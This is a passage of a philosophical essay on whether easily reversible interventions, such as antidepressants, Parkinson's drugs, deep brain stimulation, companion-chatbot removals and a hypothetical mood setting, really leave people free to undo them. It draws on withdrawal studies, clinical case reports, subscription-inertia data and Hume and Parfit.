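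Critics think such figures make stopping look too easy. Moncrieff and colleagues, in *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*, reanalysed Henssler's data and reached a different estimate. They note that half of British users have taken antidepressants for more than a year, and nearly half of American users for more than five. Baethge, Bschor and Henssler (2025) replied in *Double counting, double standards* that the reanalysis left out 97 per cent of the patients and ignored the placebo results. The critics answered in *False reassurances based on inadequate data not helpful* that subtracting the placebo rate treats a passing headache as equal to a disabling reaction.

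That last objection is a good reason to question the headline rates, but it doesn't justify ignoring placebo groups, and Henssler's separate figures for severe symptoms partly address it. They suggest that stopping the drug causes severe symptoms in about two people in a hundred. The risk to each patient is small, but millions take the drugs, so many people could be affected.

It is less clear whether the risk grows with years of use. In 38 of the trials that Kalfas and colleagues reviewed, researchers followed people for two weeks at most. The ANTLER trial suggested that severe withdrawal is infrequent even after prolonged treatment. But the guideline *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* warns that up to half of long-term users may have symptoms when they stop, usually mild to moderate and resolving within a few weeks. In *Post-acute withdrawal syndrome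 (PAWS) after stopping antidepressants*, Rennwald and Hengartner (2025) found only seven suitable studies of symptoms lasting six weeks or more. One small cohort put the prevalence at 15 per cent.

### Stopping dopamine agonists

Dopamine agonists, a class of Parkinson's drugs, can cause compulsive gambling and shopping, and a patient who develops such an urge has a strong reason to stop taking them. But stopping can cause a withdrawal syndrome, with anxiety, low mood and craving. According to NewYork-Presbyterian's *Reducing Dosage of Parkinson's Drugs Can Cause Symptoms*, which announced the study that first defined the syndrome, these symptoms resemble cocaine withdrawal, and other Parkinson's drugs do not relieve them.

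The Hospitalist's *Dopamine agonist withdrawal syndrome frequency determined prospectively* describes a European study of 51 Parkinson's patients who reduced or stopped dopamine agonists. Twelve (24 per cent) reported the syndrome, and four of them had severe symptoms. The study had no comparison group of patients who stayed on their usual dose. Because anxiety and depression are common in Parkinson's disease, some of the reported symptoms may not have been caused by withdrawal. The placebo results for antidepressants show how much a comparison group can change such an estimate.

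The syndrome's course is more troubling than its frequency. The German Society of Neurology's guideline, *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*, cites a cohort in which 61 per cent of patients recovered within six months, 23 per cent took more than a year, and 15 per cent could not stop the drug at all. The long-term outlook seems to depend on how much of the drug a patient has taken in total. This is the most direct evidence here that waiting makes an intervention harder to stop, but it is observational, and the patients with the greatest exposure may also have been ill for longest.

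Doctors therefore have to weigh the withdrawal syndrome against the return of the gambling or other compulsion. If a patient cannot manage without the drug, the guideline suggests finding the lowest dose that relieves the withdrawal without bringing the compulsion back, so the treatment is only partly reversed.

### Holtzheimer's trial of brain stimulation

Holtzheimer, Kelley and colleagues (2012), in *Subcallosal Cingulate Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Unipolar and Bipolar Depression*, tested what happens when a device that has relieved depression is switched off. They implanted electrodes in 17 people, ten with major depression and seven with bipolar II disorder, who had not responded to at least four treatments. The patients spent four weeks with the device off and then received 24 weeks of stimulation. By the end, their depression scores had fallen by 44 per cent on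 average.

The researchers then told patients that chance would decide whether their stimulation continued, but they switched it off for everyone who entered this phase. Stimulation in this area causes no bodily sensation, so patients could not feel the difference. The first three patients all relapsed fully within two weeks. Two of them believed that the device was still on and that their depression had returned by itself.

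The three patients whose devices had been switched off improved once stimulation resumed, but more slowly than when they had first received it. In the meantime they were very distressed and had more suicidal thoughts. The researchers abandoned the switch-off phase, and the other patients never went through it.

Three patients are too few to show how often this would happen, and the researchers knew that the stimulation was off. But the patients went back to their old state and then had trouble leaving it again, which shows that even a test period in the off-state can do harm. A person who is thinking of switching off out of curiosity might want to know that first.

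### Withdrawal or relapse?

Holtzheimer and colleagues thought the three patients had relapsed rather than suffered withdrawal, because the symptoms came back fairly slowly, were purely depressive, and eased when stimulation resumed. The timing and kind of symptoms are reasonable evidence for this, but the improvement is weaker evidence because restarting a drug or device can relieve withdrawal as well as relapse.

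Similar doubts arise with antidepressants, because poor sleep, anxiety, irritability and low mood can be signs of either withdrawal or relapse. Timing helps somewhat, since withdrawal usually begins within days and passes within weeks, whereas depression may take months to return. Dizziness also suggests withdrawal. Rey reports that depression was not among the withdrawal symptoms in the trials that Kalfas and colleagues reviewed, so a person who becomes depressed after stopping is more likely to have relapsed. But *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?* describes a study in which people who stopped scored higher than people who continued on both a withdrawal checklist and a depression questionnaire. Half of those who stopped had four or more withdrawal symptoms, compared with 21 per cent of those who continued. If the two scores rise together,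 it is hard to tell from a short study whether people are in withdrawal or have relapsed.

Mistaking withdrawal for relapse can also distort the case for continuing treatment. *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication* reports that about 40 per cent of patients who respond to an antidepressant and then switch to placebo relapse, against 20 per cent of those who stay on the drug. Many of the trials behind these figures stopped the drug quickly or abruptly. If researchers counted some withdrawal reactions as relapses, the drug would look better at preventing depression than it is.

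Someone deciding whether to undo a change needs to know whether she is experiencing relapse or withdrawal. Relapse is a good reason to resume the intervention, because it means the intervention was holding off a real problem. If her symptoms are only a reaction to stopping, she might do well to wait. But in the first bad week she can't tell which she has, and she can expect resuming to bring relief either way. She may conclude that life without the intervention is unbearable when she has so far experienced only the reaction to stopping it. A fair comparison would need a washout period, long enough for the effects of stopping to fade.

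### Losing an AI companion

Solomon and Corbit applied their theory to love as well as drugs. They argued that a couple's early excitement settles into comfort, while the pain each would feel at a separation grows. Grief is probably more than a counter-reaction, since people also mourn for reasons they can explain and would stand by. But attachment to a chatbot can make its removal painful whatever the mechanism, and companies have now removed popular chatbots several times.

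In February 2023 Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role play. Press reports described users who felt that a partner had turned cold or disappeared, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted details of suicide-prevention services. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that the change led users to see their companion as a different individual, and that this perception predicted mourning and a low opinion of the new version. Further experiments supported the finding.

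OpenAI met a similar reaction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. It restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Journalists again interviewed people who described the loss as a bereavement. Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep the model and found that some users had built their work around it and others had become attached to it as a companion. Their anger was partly about having no choice.

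The press reports show that some people suffered, but not how many or for how long. People who speak to a reporter or post in a forum are likely to be the most upset, which also limits the studies of posts. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning people to their trials at random, and the sadness they measured at the end of a month of conversations was modest. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, two weeks without AI assistants did people some good, though most had used them for productivity. The loss seems to hurt people who have become attached. They may be a small share of users but still a large number of people.

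In both the Replika and GPT-4o cases, a company made the change, and none of the users had asked to go back. If a doctor, relative or company holds a second switch to protect someone who no longer wishes to use her own, they must weigh the harm that pressing it could do to her.

### A cost that can rise with time

If Mara's setting did produce a counter-reaction that grew as in the earlier example, switching it off in the first week would mean a few poor days. By the second year, it might mean months of feeling far worse than she ever did before using it. The assistant's promise that she can switch it off at any time would still be true. But if she had agreed to the setting because it was easy to leave, that reason would no longer hold, and no one would have told her. An honest offer would have to include an estimate of how hard leaving would be after a month, a year and five years.

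The problem is worse when an intervention's harms appear slowly. Mara's distance from her sister takes a year or more to become obvious, and by then switching off does much more harm than it would have done earlier, when she had less evidence that she should.

The harm does not always grow in this way. Solomon and Corbit describe a dog that receives a single sweet, stares at the experimenter's hand for 15 to 30 seconds and then loses interest. The craving fades too quickly for a lasting cycle to form. Holtzheimer's patients also showed no obvious signs of tolerance to stimulation. At 24 weeks, ten were receiving a current of 8 milliamps and six were receiving 6. Of the eleven who had completed two years of stimulation, nine were on 6 and only one was on 8, and no patient in remission relapsed while stimulation continued. Changes in medication and electrode contacts complicate the comparison,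 but the patients did not need ever more current. Even so, the three who lost stimulation became ill again. An intervention can therefore keep its full effect for years and still be dangerous to stop, because it suppresses the original condition without curing it.

Leaving longer gaps between exposures should keep *b* small, since disuse weakens it. But Robinson and Berridge associate intermittent use with a growing craving for a drug, so a schedule that made stopping less painful might also strengthen the wish to start again.

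The usual remedy is *tapering*, or reducing the intervention in steps so that the counter-reaction can shrink along with it. Take the later case above, with *a* at 10 and *b* at 8, and assume that *b* always settles at four-fifths of *a* given time. Stopping all at once takes the person from 2 to −8. If she instead reduces *a* to 7, she drops to −1, then recovers as *b* falls to 5.6. Reducing *a* to 4 takes her to −1.6, after which *b* falls to 3.2. When she then stops, she drops to −3.2, her lowest point. An extra step with *a* at 2 would limit the lowest point to −1.6.

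Doctors have limited evidence for tapering. In 44 of the 50 studies that Kalfas and colleagues reviewed, people stopped antidepressants abruptly or over a week, so those studies provide little evidence about slower schedules. The German guideline recommends reducing dopamine agonists slowly, but notes that nobody has shown the speed of reduction to be a main cause of the withdrawal syndrome. Koschel, Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues searched for controlled studies of how to taper Parkinson's drugs and found none. Tapering also can't prevent the original illness from returning or raise a set point that has moved.

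Tapering also requires the person to stay motivated for longer. Mara could press a switch in one moment of doubt, but to taper over three months she would have to keep wanting her old mood back while each reduction made her feel worse and returning to the full setting would make her feel better within an hour.

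## Deep brain stimulation patients who refuse to have the device turned down

A few deep brain stimulation patients have been in a position similar to Mara's. Their doctors could turn the current down within minutes, but the patients did not want it lowered. Unlike Mara, they usually shared control of the device with clinicians, who controlled most of the settings. These cases therefore also bear on whether giving someone else control can make up for a patient's lack of desire to reverse the intervention.

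### Who can change the settings

Patients usually have one electrode on each side of the brain, and a wire under the skin connects each one to a battery-powered pulse generator below the collarbone. Each electrode has several contacts near its tip. Without further surgery, a clinician can choose which contacts carry current and adjust the strength, duration and frequency of the pulses.

In Parkinson's disease, the electrode often goes into the *subthalamic nucleus*, a small structure with separate regions for movement, thought and emotion. In the Brisbane patient whose case follows, doctors used three contacts on the right side at different times, and each lay within two millimetres of all three regions. Current meant to steady a hand can therefore reach tissue that affects mood, so small changes can matter a great deal.

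Patients often have their own controller, called a *patient programmer*. *Disambiguating the Psychiatric Sequelae of Parkinson's Disease, Deep Brain Stimulation, and Life Events* describes a clinic that lets most patients raise the stimulation by 0.1 to 0.2 volts a day if they become stiff, slow or shaky, and lower it as much as they need to if it causes problems. The clinic sets the range for both adjustments.

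Rules that let patients lower the stimulation freely and restrict increases suit someone who dislikes a side effect, and they slow down someone who craves more. But a patient who likes how the stimulation affects his mood won't want to lower it, so any reduction has to come from the clinic.

### The Brisbane case

*Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a 64-year-old factory supervisor who had had Parkinson's disease for five years. Nausea limited how much of the usual medication he could take. He had a history of mild to moderate depression and had withdrawn socially since his diagnosis. Neither he nor his family had any history of bipolar disorder.

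The operation worked well. On a standard scale of movement problems, where higher is worse, his score fell from 47 without medication to 12 with stimulation. His depression and anxiety also lifted, by his own account "the minute I opened my eyes". Six months later he told interviewers that he looked forward to each day and enjoyed mixing with people. A psychiatrist who saw him at his check-ups found him talkative and mildly elated. He admitted to being more verbally aggressive, though he thought this had always been in him.

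He and his wife strongly resisted further adjustments to the device. "I'm deadly worried about going back to being depressed and anxious," he said, and he doubted that he could pull himself out again. His wife remembered him sitting in front of the television or lying in bed all day, and she thought it was good that he now went out with friends or went fishing.

Nine months after the operation he still had some symptoms on his left side, so his doctors switched on a second contact in the right electrode during a hospital stay. They saw no immediate change in his mental state. A week after he went home, his family contacted the clinic because he was preoccupied with gambling and constantly irritable. He refused to come in for an adjustment. Then the police caught him driving dangerously, and at an emergency assessment psychiatrists found him floridly manic. He believed that the clinicians,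 senior police officers and his wife were conspiring to damage his reputation, and he threatened to kill her.

When the doctors turned the device off, his movement problems came back at once, but the mania continued. He spent six weeks as an involuntary patient in a psychiatric ward, where doctors treated him with lithium and an antipsychotic. When he left, still on lithium, he and his family asked the clinic to turn the device back on. The doctors gradually returned the stimulation to its earlier level, and his good mood came back without the mania. He did not accept that the stimulation was connected with the episode or that he had been psychiatrically ill.

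For the first nine months, the man had no motive to undo the intervention, and the safeguard depended on his having one. He was contented and feared returning to his earlier state, which was understandable given his history. According to AMJ's *Parkinson's Disease After DBS*, which summarises a 2026 interview study, even patients who had improved considerably still feared that their symptoms would return.

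It is harder to say that he was wrong. His wife approved of the change, and her opinion is better evidence of endorsement than his because stimulation wasn't affecting her mood, although she also benefited from no longer having to worry about him at home all day. His later request to restart the device is also some evidence, because he made it after six weeks without stimulation. But by then he needed the device to move well, and he still did not believe that he had been ill. We can't tell how much he wanted the mood back and how much he wanted the use of his left arm.

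The mania was a different kind of failure. In Pugh's terms, it was reversible simpliciter because it ended, but not in the full-blooded sense, because switching off the device did not end it. Pugh is somewhat reassured that the brain seems to take years to reorganise under stimulation, which gives patients time to stop first. The Brisbane man did not have that time, because his mania appeared soon after a change of settings, and it continued for six weeks after the stimulation stopped.

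His doctors believed this was the first such case reported. They could not show how long the mania would have lasted without lithium, or whether stimulation had started an episode that then ran its own course. But they describe the earlier elation as a milder change that had been present for nine months before the mania developed. If the two were stages of one disturbance, the elation that he and his wife were defending was also an early sign of the mania, though nobody could have known that from how he felt.

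### Asking to be a little happier

The Nautilus article *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, extracted from a 2018 book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Surgeons had put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and the stimulation had helped. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10.

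At 1 volt, the patient rated his happiness at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 2 volts, his ratings were 3 and 6. At 4 volts, he rated his happiness at 10, reported no anxiety, and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts, he described the feeling as "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which left him with roughly normal levels of both. The next day he asked for a higher setting because he felt he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. The patient gave in and went home, and eventually stopped coming for check-ups.

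Synofzik told the patient that people should leave room for their mood to rise as well as fall, so that good events can still feel good. In 2012 he and two colleagues published the case. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* argues that doctors need not go beyond a therapeutic setting just because a patient wants it, and adds that patients do not decide how to calibrate a heart pacemaker. Synofzik and his colleagues objected that nobody had shown a lasting benefit, that a small increase could tip a good mood into mania, and that the treatment is very expensive. They did not think it inherently wrong to raise someone's happiness with electrodes.

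The pacemaker comparison is weak because a cardiologist can read a heart rhythm from a trace, whereas Synofzik had to ask his patient how each voltage felt. The worry about mania is stronger, and the Brisbane case supports it. If a patient's reports become unreliable at some voltage, someone else also has to check whether he has reached it.

The ratings also suggest that the strongest setting isn't always the hardest to leave. At 5 volts the man was anxious enough to want less. At 4 volts he had no such complaint, and if Synofzik had sent him home on that setting, he might never have asked to come down. However, he made his request at 3 volts, in a nearly normal mood, a day after he had felt better. Wanting to feel that way again need not mean that the stimulation had damaged his judgement, since a person with sound judgement might also want another holiday after a good one.

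The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys told a Dutch newspaper about a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose compulsions had not improved after the operation. But on one setting she suddenly felt very happy, and she asked Denys to leave it alone. He answered that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and he turned the device off.

Denys could say this because the setting had failed to treat the patient's compulsions. If it had relieved them as well as making her happy, he would not have had that reason to switch it off. A clinician who controlled Mara's switch would also lack that reason, because her setting is meant to improve her mood and has done so.

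### Refusing removal

Patients who are distressed after the operation may also refuse. In one published case, a patient with severe depression that other treatments had not helped felt estranged from themselves after receiving an implant and attempted suicide. Doctors advised removing the implant, but the patient resisted consenting.

A patient in that position may have refused because removal means another brain operation, because it felt like giving up on a last chance of recovery, or because they thought life without the device would be even worse. Stimulation could have influenced the refusal, but someone whose judgement was unaffected might also have refused.

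The case also shows that undoing an implant can mean either stopping the current, which takes a moment, or removing the hardware, which requires surgery and, ordinarily, the patient's agreement. *Removing and reimplanting deep brain stimulation therapy devices in resistant OCD* reports on a patient who did not respond to a first device and received another. Its conclusion treats removal and reimplantation as part of the therapy's reversibility but acknowledges that a second operation has its own risks. Patients who value the device, or who are simply tired of operations, will probably count those risks as reasons to keep it.

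### Compulsive self-stimulation

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) is the best-known report of addiction to a brain implant. The patient was a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She could adjust the current with a dial, and she found that the stimulation also gave her erotic sensations.

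Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the central passage of the report. The patient got the most pleasure from continuous stimulation at 75 per cent of the maximum, often with short bursts at full strength. The stimulation aroused her but did not produce orgasm. She continued despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to increase its effect. Over the last two years she also had frequent anxiety attacks and long periods of almost complete inactivity.

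Portenoy and colleagues also measured the current's effects on her. During stimulation her pupils widened, the left side of her body became weak and lost feeling, and she did worse on verbal tests but better on spatial ones. Her brain used more glucose on both sides, although the electrode was only on the right. The stimulation had wide effects, but these measurements don't show which of them drove her to repeat it.

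Unlike the Brisbane man, she sometimes wanted to be stopped. She would beg for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, then demand it back after a short break. Her craving did not remove her wish to stop, but the wish never lasted long enough to protect her. Her case also shows how a second person can fail as a safeguard, because anyone who took the stimulator away had to decide whether to follow her earlier request to keep it from her or her later demand to return it.

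The report's claim to have established a potential for addiction calls for caution. According to geekonacid's blog post *woman addicted to brain implant* (2009), the woman already had a history of heavy addiction to opioid painkillers and alcohol. If so, she may have been unusually vulnerable, and her case is a poor guide to how an implant would affect other people. Mind Hacks mentions a later report, from 2005, of a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of a morphine-like sensation he got by switching his device on and off. His case is far milder, and most patients now have controllers with limits that her dial evidently lacked.

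### How much these cases prove

Single case reports establish that a patient can resist having a device turned down and that mania can continue after stimulation stops. They can't show how often either happens, because doctors write up single cases that are unusual. A review of 82 reports on 1,398 people with Parkinson's disease, cited in the *Disambiguating* article, found hypomania (a milder form of mania) in 4 per cent and personality change in fewer than 0.5 per cent. Some of the patients with hypomania presumably accepted an adjustment without complaint, and the review's figure does not separate them from those who fought to keep the setting.

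Not every change of mood after surgery comes from the device. Mr. R, the patient in the *Disambiguating* article, had two bad episodes. In the first, he became angry enough to crush his own glasses, and the anger went away within two days of his clinicians moving the stimulation to a different contact. In the second, 17 months after they first programmed the device, he grew paranoid and reckless. No change in settings preceded this episode, and he began to improve before anyone altered them. His doctors blamed his worsening illness, heavy drinking, job loss, lawsuit against his employer and quarrels with his wife.

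If a clinician had blamed the device the second time and turned it down, the patient's movements would have worsened and the causes of his distress would have remained. People who control someone else's device can easily make that mistake, because adjusting it is the one remedy readily available to them.

### Does stimulation change personality?

The philosopher Frederic Gilbert and colleagues think ethicists have written far too much about personality change given how little evidence there is. UCSF Decision Lab's *Personality changes in deep brain stimulation* (2018), an account of a seminar on their paper, notes that robust evidence is scarce in more than 1,500 publications. By Gilbert and colleagues' count, only 12.5 per cent of first-hand studies provided significant evidence linking stimulation to changes in personality, identity or autonomy. The eight studies that investigated such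 changes all lacked a control group. A patient who behaves differently after surgery may instead be struggling to adjust to life without an illness, or may have an existing psychiatric problem that relief from tremor exposed.

Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agree that these changes seem relatively rare and that ethicists should pay more attention to how often they occur. But they doubt that the trials Gilbert wants could always identify what caused a change. Suppose researchers compare the same patients with their devices on and off. If personality changes while the device is on but the illness doesn't improve, the current is probably acting on personality directly. If the illness improves but personality stays the same, relief from the illness is evidently not enough on its own to change personality.

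Often, however, a patient's personality changes as the illness improves, and the personality change disappears when the device is turned off. This could happen whether stimulation changes personality directly or does so by relieving the illness. To tell which, researchers would need a comparison group whose illness had improved just as much by some other means, but few people who receive stimulation have another treatment that works as well.

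The Brisbane man's elation is hard to classify because it arrived with relief from his movement problems, and he regained both when the device went back on. The speed of the first change suggests that stimulation affected his mood directly, though waking from brain surgery with high hopes might have lifted it. His doctors' computer model also suggests a direct effect. They estimated that, at the contact he used for most of the first nine months, current filled 85 per cent of the right nucleus's emotional region and 13 per cent of its movement region. They caution that their anatomical findings need to be replicated in a larger sample.

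Pugh and colleagues think the cause matters less than Gilbert supposes, because a troubling change in someone's character deserves attention whether the stimulation or the recovery caused it. This seems right about the wish to reverse the change, since in both cases the patient decides about the device after changing. But the cause affects what a clinician can offer. If current is spilling into nearby tissue, redirecting it may restore the old mood while keeping the hand steady. If relief from illness changed the patient, the old mood may not return unless the illness does.

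In their reply, they also identify a difference between implants and drugs that matters more here than the dispute over cause. A drug wears off, and the patient usually has to decide to take the next dose, often when little of the last one is still acting. Stimulation continues until somebody stops it, so the patient considers stopping while the current is on. Mara's setting works the same way. If it lapsed each month unless she renewed it, she would at least have to act to keep it, but if she renewed it before it lapsed, she would still be deciding while it was on.

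In *He's Back so I'm Not Alone* (2020), Thomson, Segrave and colleagues interviewed 11 people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers before surgery and nine months after it. Participants described both good and bad changes in personality. The Brisbane clinicians interviewed ten patients, including the factory supervisor, whose mood or behaviour had changed after surgery, and also interviewed their spouses. Many interviewees thought the new behaviour reflected the person's "real" or "younger" self. Those who had noticed the behaviour change with the device's settings were more likely to consider it inauthentic.

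de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, interviewed 18 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who were receiving stimulation in the nucleus accumbens. The patients described changes in their mood, emotions, self-confidence and assertiveness. The researchers asked separately whether they felt changed as people, because someone can feel less anxious without feeling like somebody else. They found that what patients wanted and what they thought authentic could come apart. A patient might dislike a change and still say that it was more who they really were, which de Haan and colleagues call a powerful reason to embrace it anyway.

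A patient who thinks this way has a motive to keep a change even if she doesn't enjoy it. She may even think that a clinician who offers to restore her baseline is trying to take away her real self. She could be right, particularly if illness had kept her from living as she wished for many years, but stimulation might also produce this view. Synofzik and the psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer argued in 2008 that the decisive ethical question is whether patients think a change is good or bad. That test would seem to favour giving the Tübingen patient his extra voltage. De Haan and colleagues object that the patient's own view may be unreliable in mania or hypomania, which is when a clinician most needs another test.

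### When clinicians hold the switch

The four questions about restoration, control, motive and the cost of going back locate the trouble differently in each case.

| Case | Where the safeguard was weak | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| Brisbane, mild elation | Motive: he and his wife wanted to keep it | Clinicians met resistance to further adjustments |
| Brisbane, mania | Motive at first, then restoration: switching off did not end it | His family raised the alarm; clinicians switched off once he was in custody |
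| Tübingen, request for more | No known failure | The neurologist refused |
| Happy patient with compulsions | Motive: she wanted to keep the setting | The psychiatrist switched off |
| Refused removal | Motive, and the burden of another operation | Doctors advised removal |
| Self-stimulation | Control: she could not keep to her own limits | Others could limit her access, but she demanded the stimulator back |

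Synofzik could easily refuse an increase because his patient could not raise the voltage himself. Lowering a setting that a patient already has and likes is much harder, because the clinician needs either the patient to come in and consent or legal authority to proceed without consent. The initial setting therefore matters a great deal when the device may affect the patient's wish to change it.

Control by clinicians also carried risks. The clinicians who could turn down the Brisbane man's device had also switched on its second contact, which preceded his mania. They had a good reason to switch it on, because he still had symptoms. Once he was manic, he took them for conspirators, so an offer of help from the clinic would have looked to him like part of the plot. His family could still see that something was wrong, but they had no control over the device.

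Pugh and colleagues warn that medical teams may have to choose between what a patient wants under stimulation and what the same patient wants in the long term without it. In a Dutch case, the patient made the choice while the device was off. During their patient's mania, the Brisbane clinicians did not have to choose between his conflicting wishes, because he was threatening his wife's life and the law let them treat him without his agreement. They had no such authority, and should not have had it, in the nine months when he was going fishing, seeing friends and speaking a little too sharply.

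## Whether an unused undo option shows that a person approves

For nine months the Brisbane man could have asked his clinic for a weaker setting, and he never did. Mara has left her switch alone for longer, with less standing in her way. An onlooker might take this as a sign that they both approve of the change. In Mara's case the reasoning would be:

1. Mara can switch the setting off whenever she likes.
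2. She has not switched it off.
3. If she did not approve of the setting, she would have switched it off.
4. Therefore, she approves of it.

Premises 1 and 2 are true, and people who argue this way often leave premise 3 unstated.

If "approve" means only that Mara likes the setting now, premise 3 is probably true, but we learn only what she would have told us if we had asked. A safeguard needs the stronger conclusion that she endorses the setting. Premise 3 must then mean that someone who approved only because of the setting would have switched it off, but such a person is content and has no reason to do so.

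### Putting numbers on the inference

Premise 3 is never certain, even for an ordinary switch, so it is better to ask how far non-use should change our opinion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. Let E mean that a person endorses the change, and N that she has left the undo option unused:

P(E given N) = P(N given E) × P(E) ÷ [P(N given E) × P(E) + P(N given not E) × P(not E)]

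In an invented example, 1,000 people have had a change they can undo, and half of them endorse it, so P(E) starts at 0.5. Of the 500 endorsers, 490 (98 per cent) leave the option unused, and the rest try it out of curiosity or by accident. Of the 500 non-endorsers, 150 (30 per cent) also leave it unused. So 490 of the 640 people who have not used the option endorse the change, and the probability that any one of them endorses it has risen from 0.5 to about 0.77.

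Now suppose that the change is self-entrenching and 97 per cent of the non-endorsers, or 485 people, leave the option unused. Then 490 of the 975 non-users endorse the change, so the probability that a non-user endorses it is still about 0.50. More people keep this change than the first one, 975 against 640, and a company that sold Mara's setting could truthfully advertise the higher figure, even though keeping the change is almost no evidence of endorsement.

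Using the switch would also be weaker evidence of disapproval in the second group. In the first group, 350 of the 360 people who use it do not endorse the change, compared with 15 of the 25 who use it in the second.

The calculation does not show that Mara disapproves. The setting removed her motive to undo it, so the fact that she hasn't is not evidence either way. Someone who began with a probability of 0.9 that she approves, perhaps because the setting had a good record, should still be at 0.9 after years of non-use.

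### Subscriptions that people forget to cancel

People also leave an undo option unused when nothing has altered their mood or values. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) estimates how often this happens from US payment card records for ten large monthly subscription services. A subscription renews automatically while the card is valid. When a bank replaces an expired or missing card, the subscriber usually has to enter the new details or lose the service. A new card should not affect how much anyone enjoys a service, so a jump in cancellations when cards are replaced suggests that some subscribers had been paying without deciding to.

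The researchers followed 635,021 subscriptions. Around the time a payment card was replaced, the share of original subscribers who remained fell by 8 percentage points a month, compared with 2 points in other months. One service lost more than 30 per cent of its subscribers at replacement. Spending on the replaced cards recovered almost fully within two months, and spending on groceries and petrol recovered completely, which makes it less likely that people had moved their subscriptions to another card.

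Einav and colleagues fitted two models to these records. In one, subscribers cancel a service they no longer value only in months when they think about it. The estimated chance of this averaged 18 per cent a month and ranged from about 4 to 50 per cent across the services. In the other model, subscribers always pay attention but find cancelling a nuisance. The researchers could not separate the two explanations with these data, though they suspect inattention matters more. Inertia raised sellers' revenue by an average of 87 per cent in the first model and 120 per cent in the second. At one service, the average subscription lasted 14.2 months, but the inattention model implies that fully attentive subscribers would have left after 3.9.

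These estimates provide some of the inputs for the Bayesian calculation. If someone who has stopped wanting a service has an 18 per cent chance of attending to it each month, the chance that they are still paying for it six months later is 0.82⁶, or about 30 per cent, the figure in the first example. The table shows the same calculation for other cases, assuming that the person's dislike lasts throughout, that the prior probability of endorsement is 0.5, and that 98 per cent of people who endorse the service or setting keep it.

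| Case | Non-endorsers who still have it | Probability of endorsement after non-use |
|---|---|---|
| Service with the most attentive subscribers, six months | 1.5% | 0.98 |
| Average attention, one year | 9% | 0.91 |
| Average attention, six months | 30% | 0.77 |
| Service with the least attentive subscribers, six months | 76% | 0.56 |
| Mara's setting, any period | 97% | 0.50 |

A subscriber who dislikes a service will eventually notice the charge, so a year of payments is better evidence of approval than six months. But if Mara goes another year without using the switch, that adds no evidence that she approves, because whatever kept her from using it in the first year still does.

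Forcing a decision also works better for subscribers. According to the inattention model, requiring an active choice every six months would remove 45 per cent of the revenue that inertia adds. The same requirement would do little for Mara, who would still be deciding with her setting on. (A lapse is not a clear verdict either. About 20 per cent of accounts that dropped a service for two months or more came back to it within the 25 months of the study.)

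### Hume's sleeping passenger

Political philosophers have long argued over a similar inference, that anyone who stays in a country has tacitly consented to its government. Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* that people can consent in this way only if they believe the matter depends on their choice, and most people think they owe allegiance by birth. He added that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages could not leave anyway. Hume compared the inference to saying that a man freely accepts a captain's authority by remaining on board, even though he was carried onto the ship asleep and would drown if he left.

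Hume's ship resembles an intervention that is dangerous to stop, such as the stimulation Holtzheimer's patients received. If a patient keeps her device on because she relapsed the last time it was off, that does not show she is glad she had the operation. But Mara boarded awake and can step ashore the same day. She knows that the choice is hers and that leaving is easy, so Hume's objections would not rule out counting her staying as consent.

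Another passage in the essay is closer to her case. Hume observes that new governments usually begin by force and that their subjects obey at first out of fear. Over time the people get used to the ruling family, until they "willingly consent" because they think that long possession has given the prince a title to rule. Their consent is sincere, but the prince's rule produced it. An observer who noted only that nobody was rebelling or emigrating would eventually report approval for any government that lasted, whether it had ruled well or badly.

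### Wants that the change itself supplies

Perhaps we should look at Mara's well-being rather than her consent. According to one family of theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and Mara wants to keep her setting and does keep it.

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, tests such theories with an imaginary drug. Someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with it. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but becomes very painful if you do not satisfy it within an hour. You will always have ample supplies, and neither the injections nor their after-effects will feel good or bad. You would prefer not to become an addict and would always regret having become one, but only mildly, because the main nuisance is remembering to carry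 the drug.

A theory that adds up all of a person's satisfied desires, weighted by strength, implies that the injection benefits you, because it frustrates one fairly weak desire but lets you satisfy a very strong one every morning for life. Parfit finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree. If satisfying a desire that someone has just created in you does you no good, then your daily use of the drug is no evidence that you are better off.

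Parfit's remedy is to count only *global* preferences, which concern a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to be an addict, both before the injection and after it, so counting only your global preferences gives the right answer. But this remedy depends on your still having the regret after you take the drug. Mara's setting has removed her regret, so if we asked her about her life as a whole, she would say she was glad to have accepted the offer.

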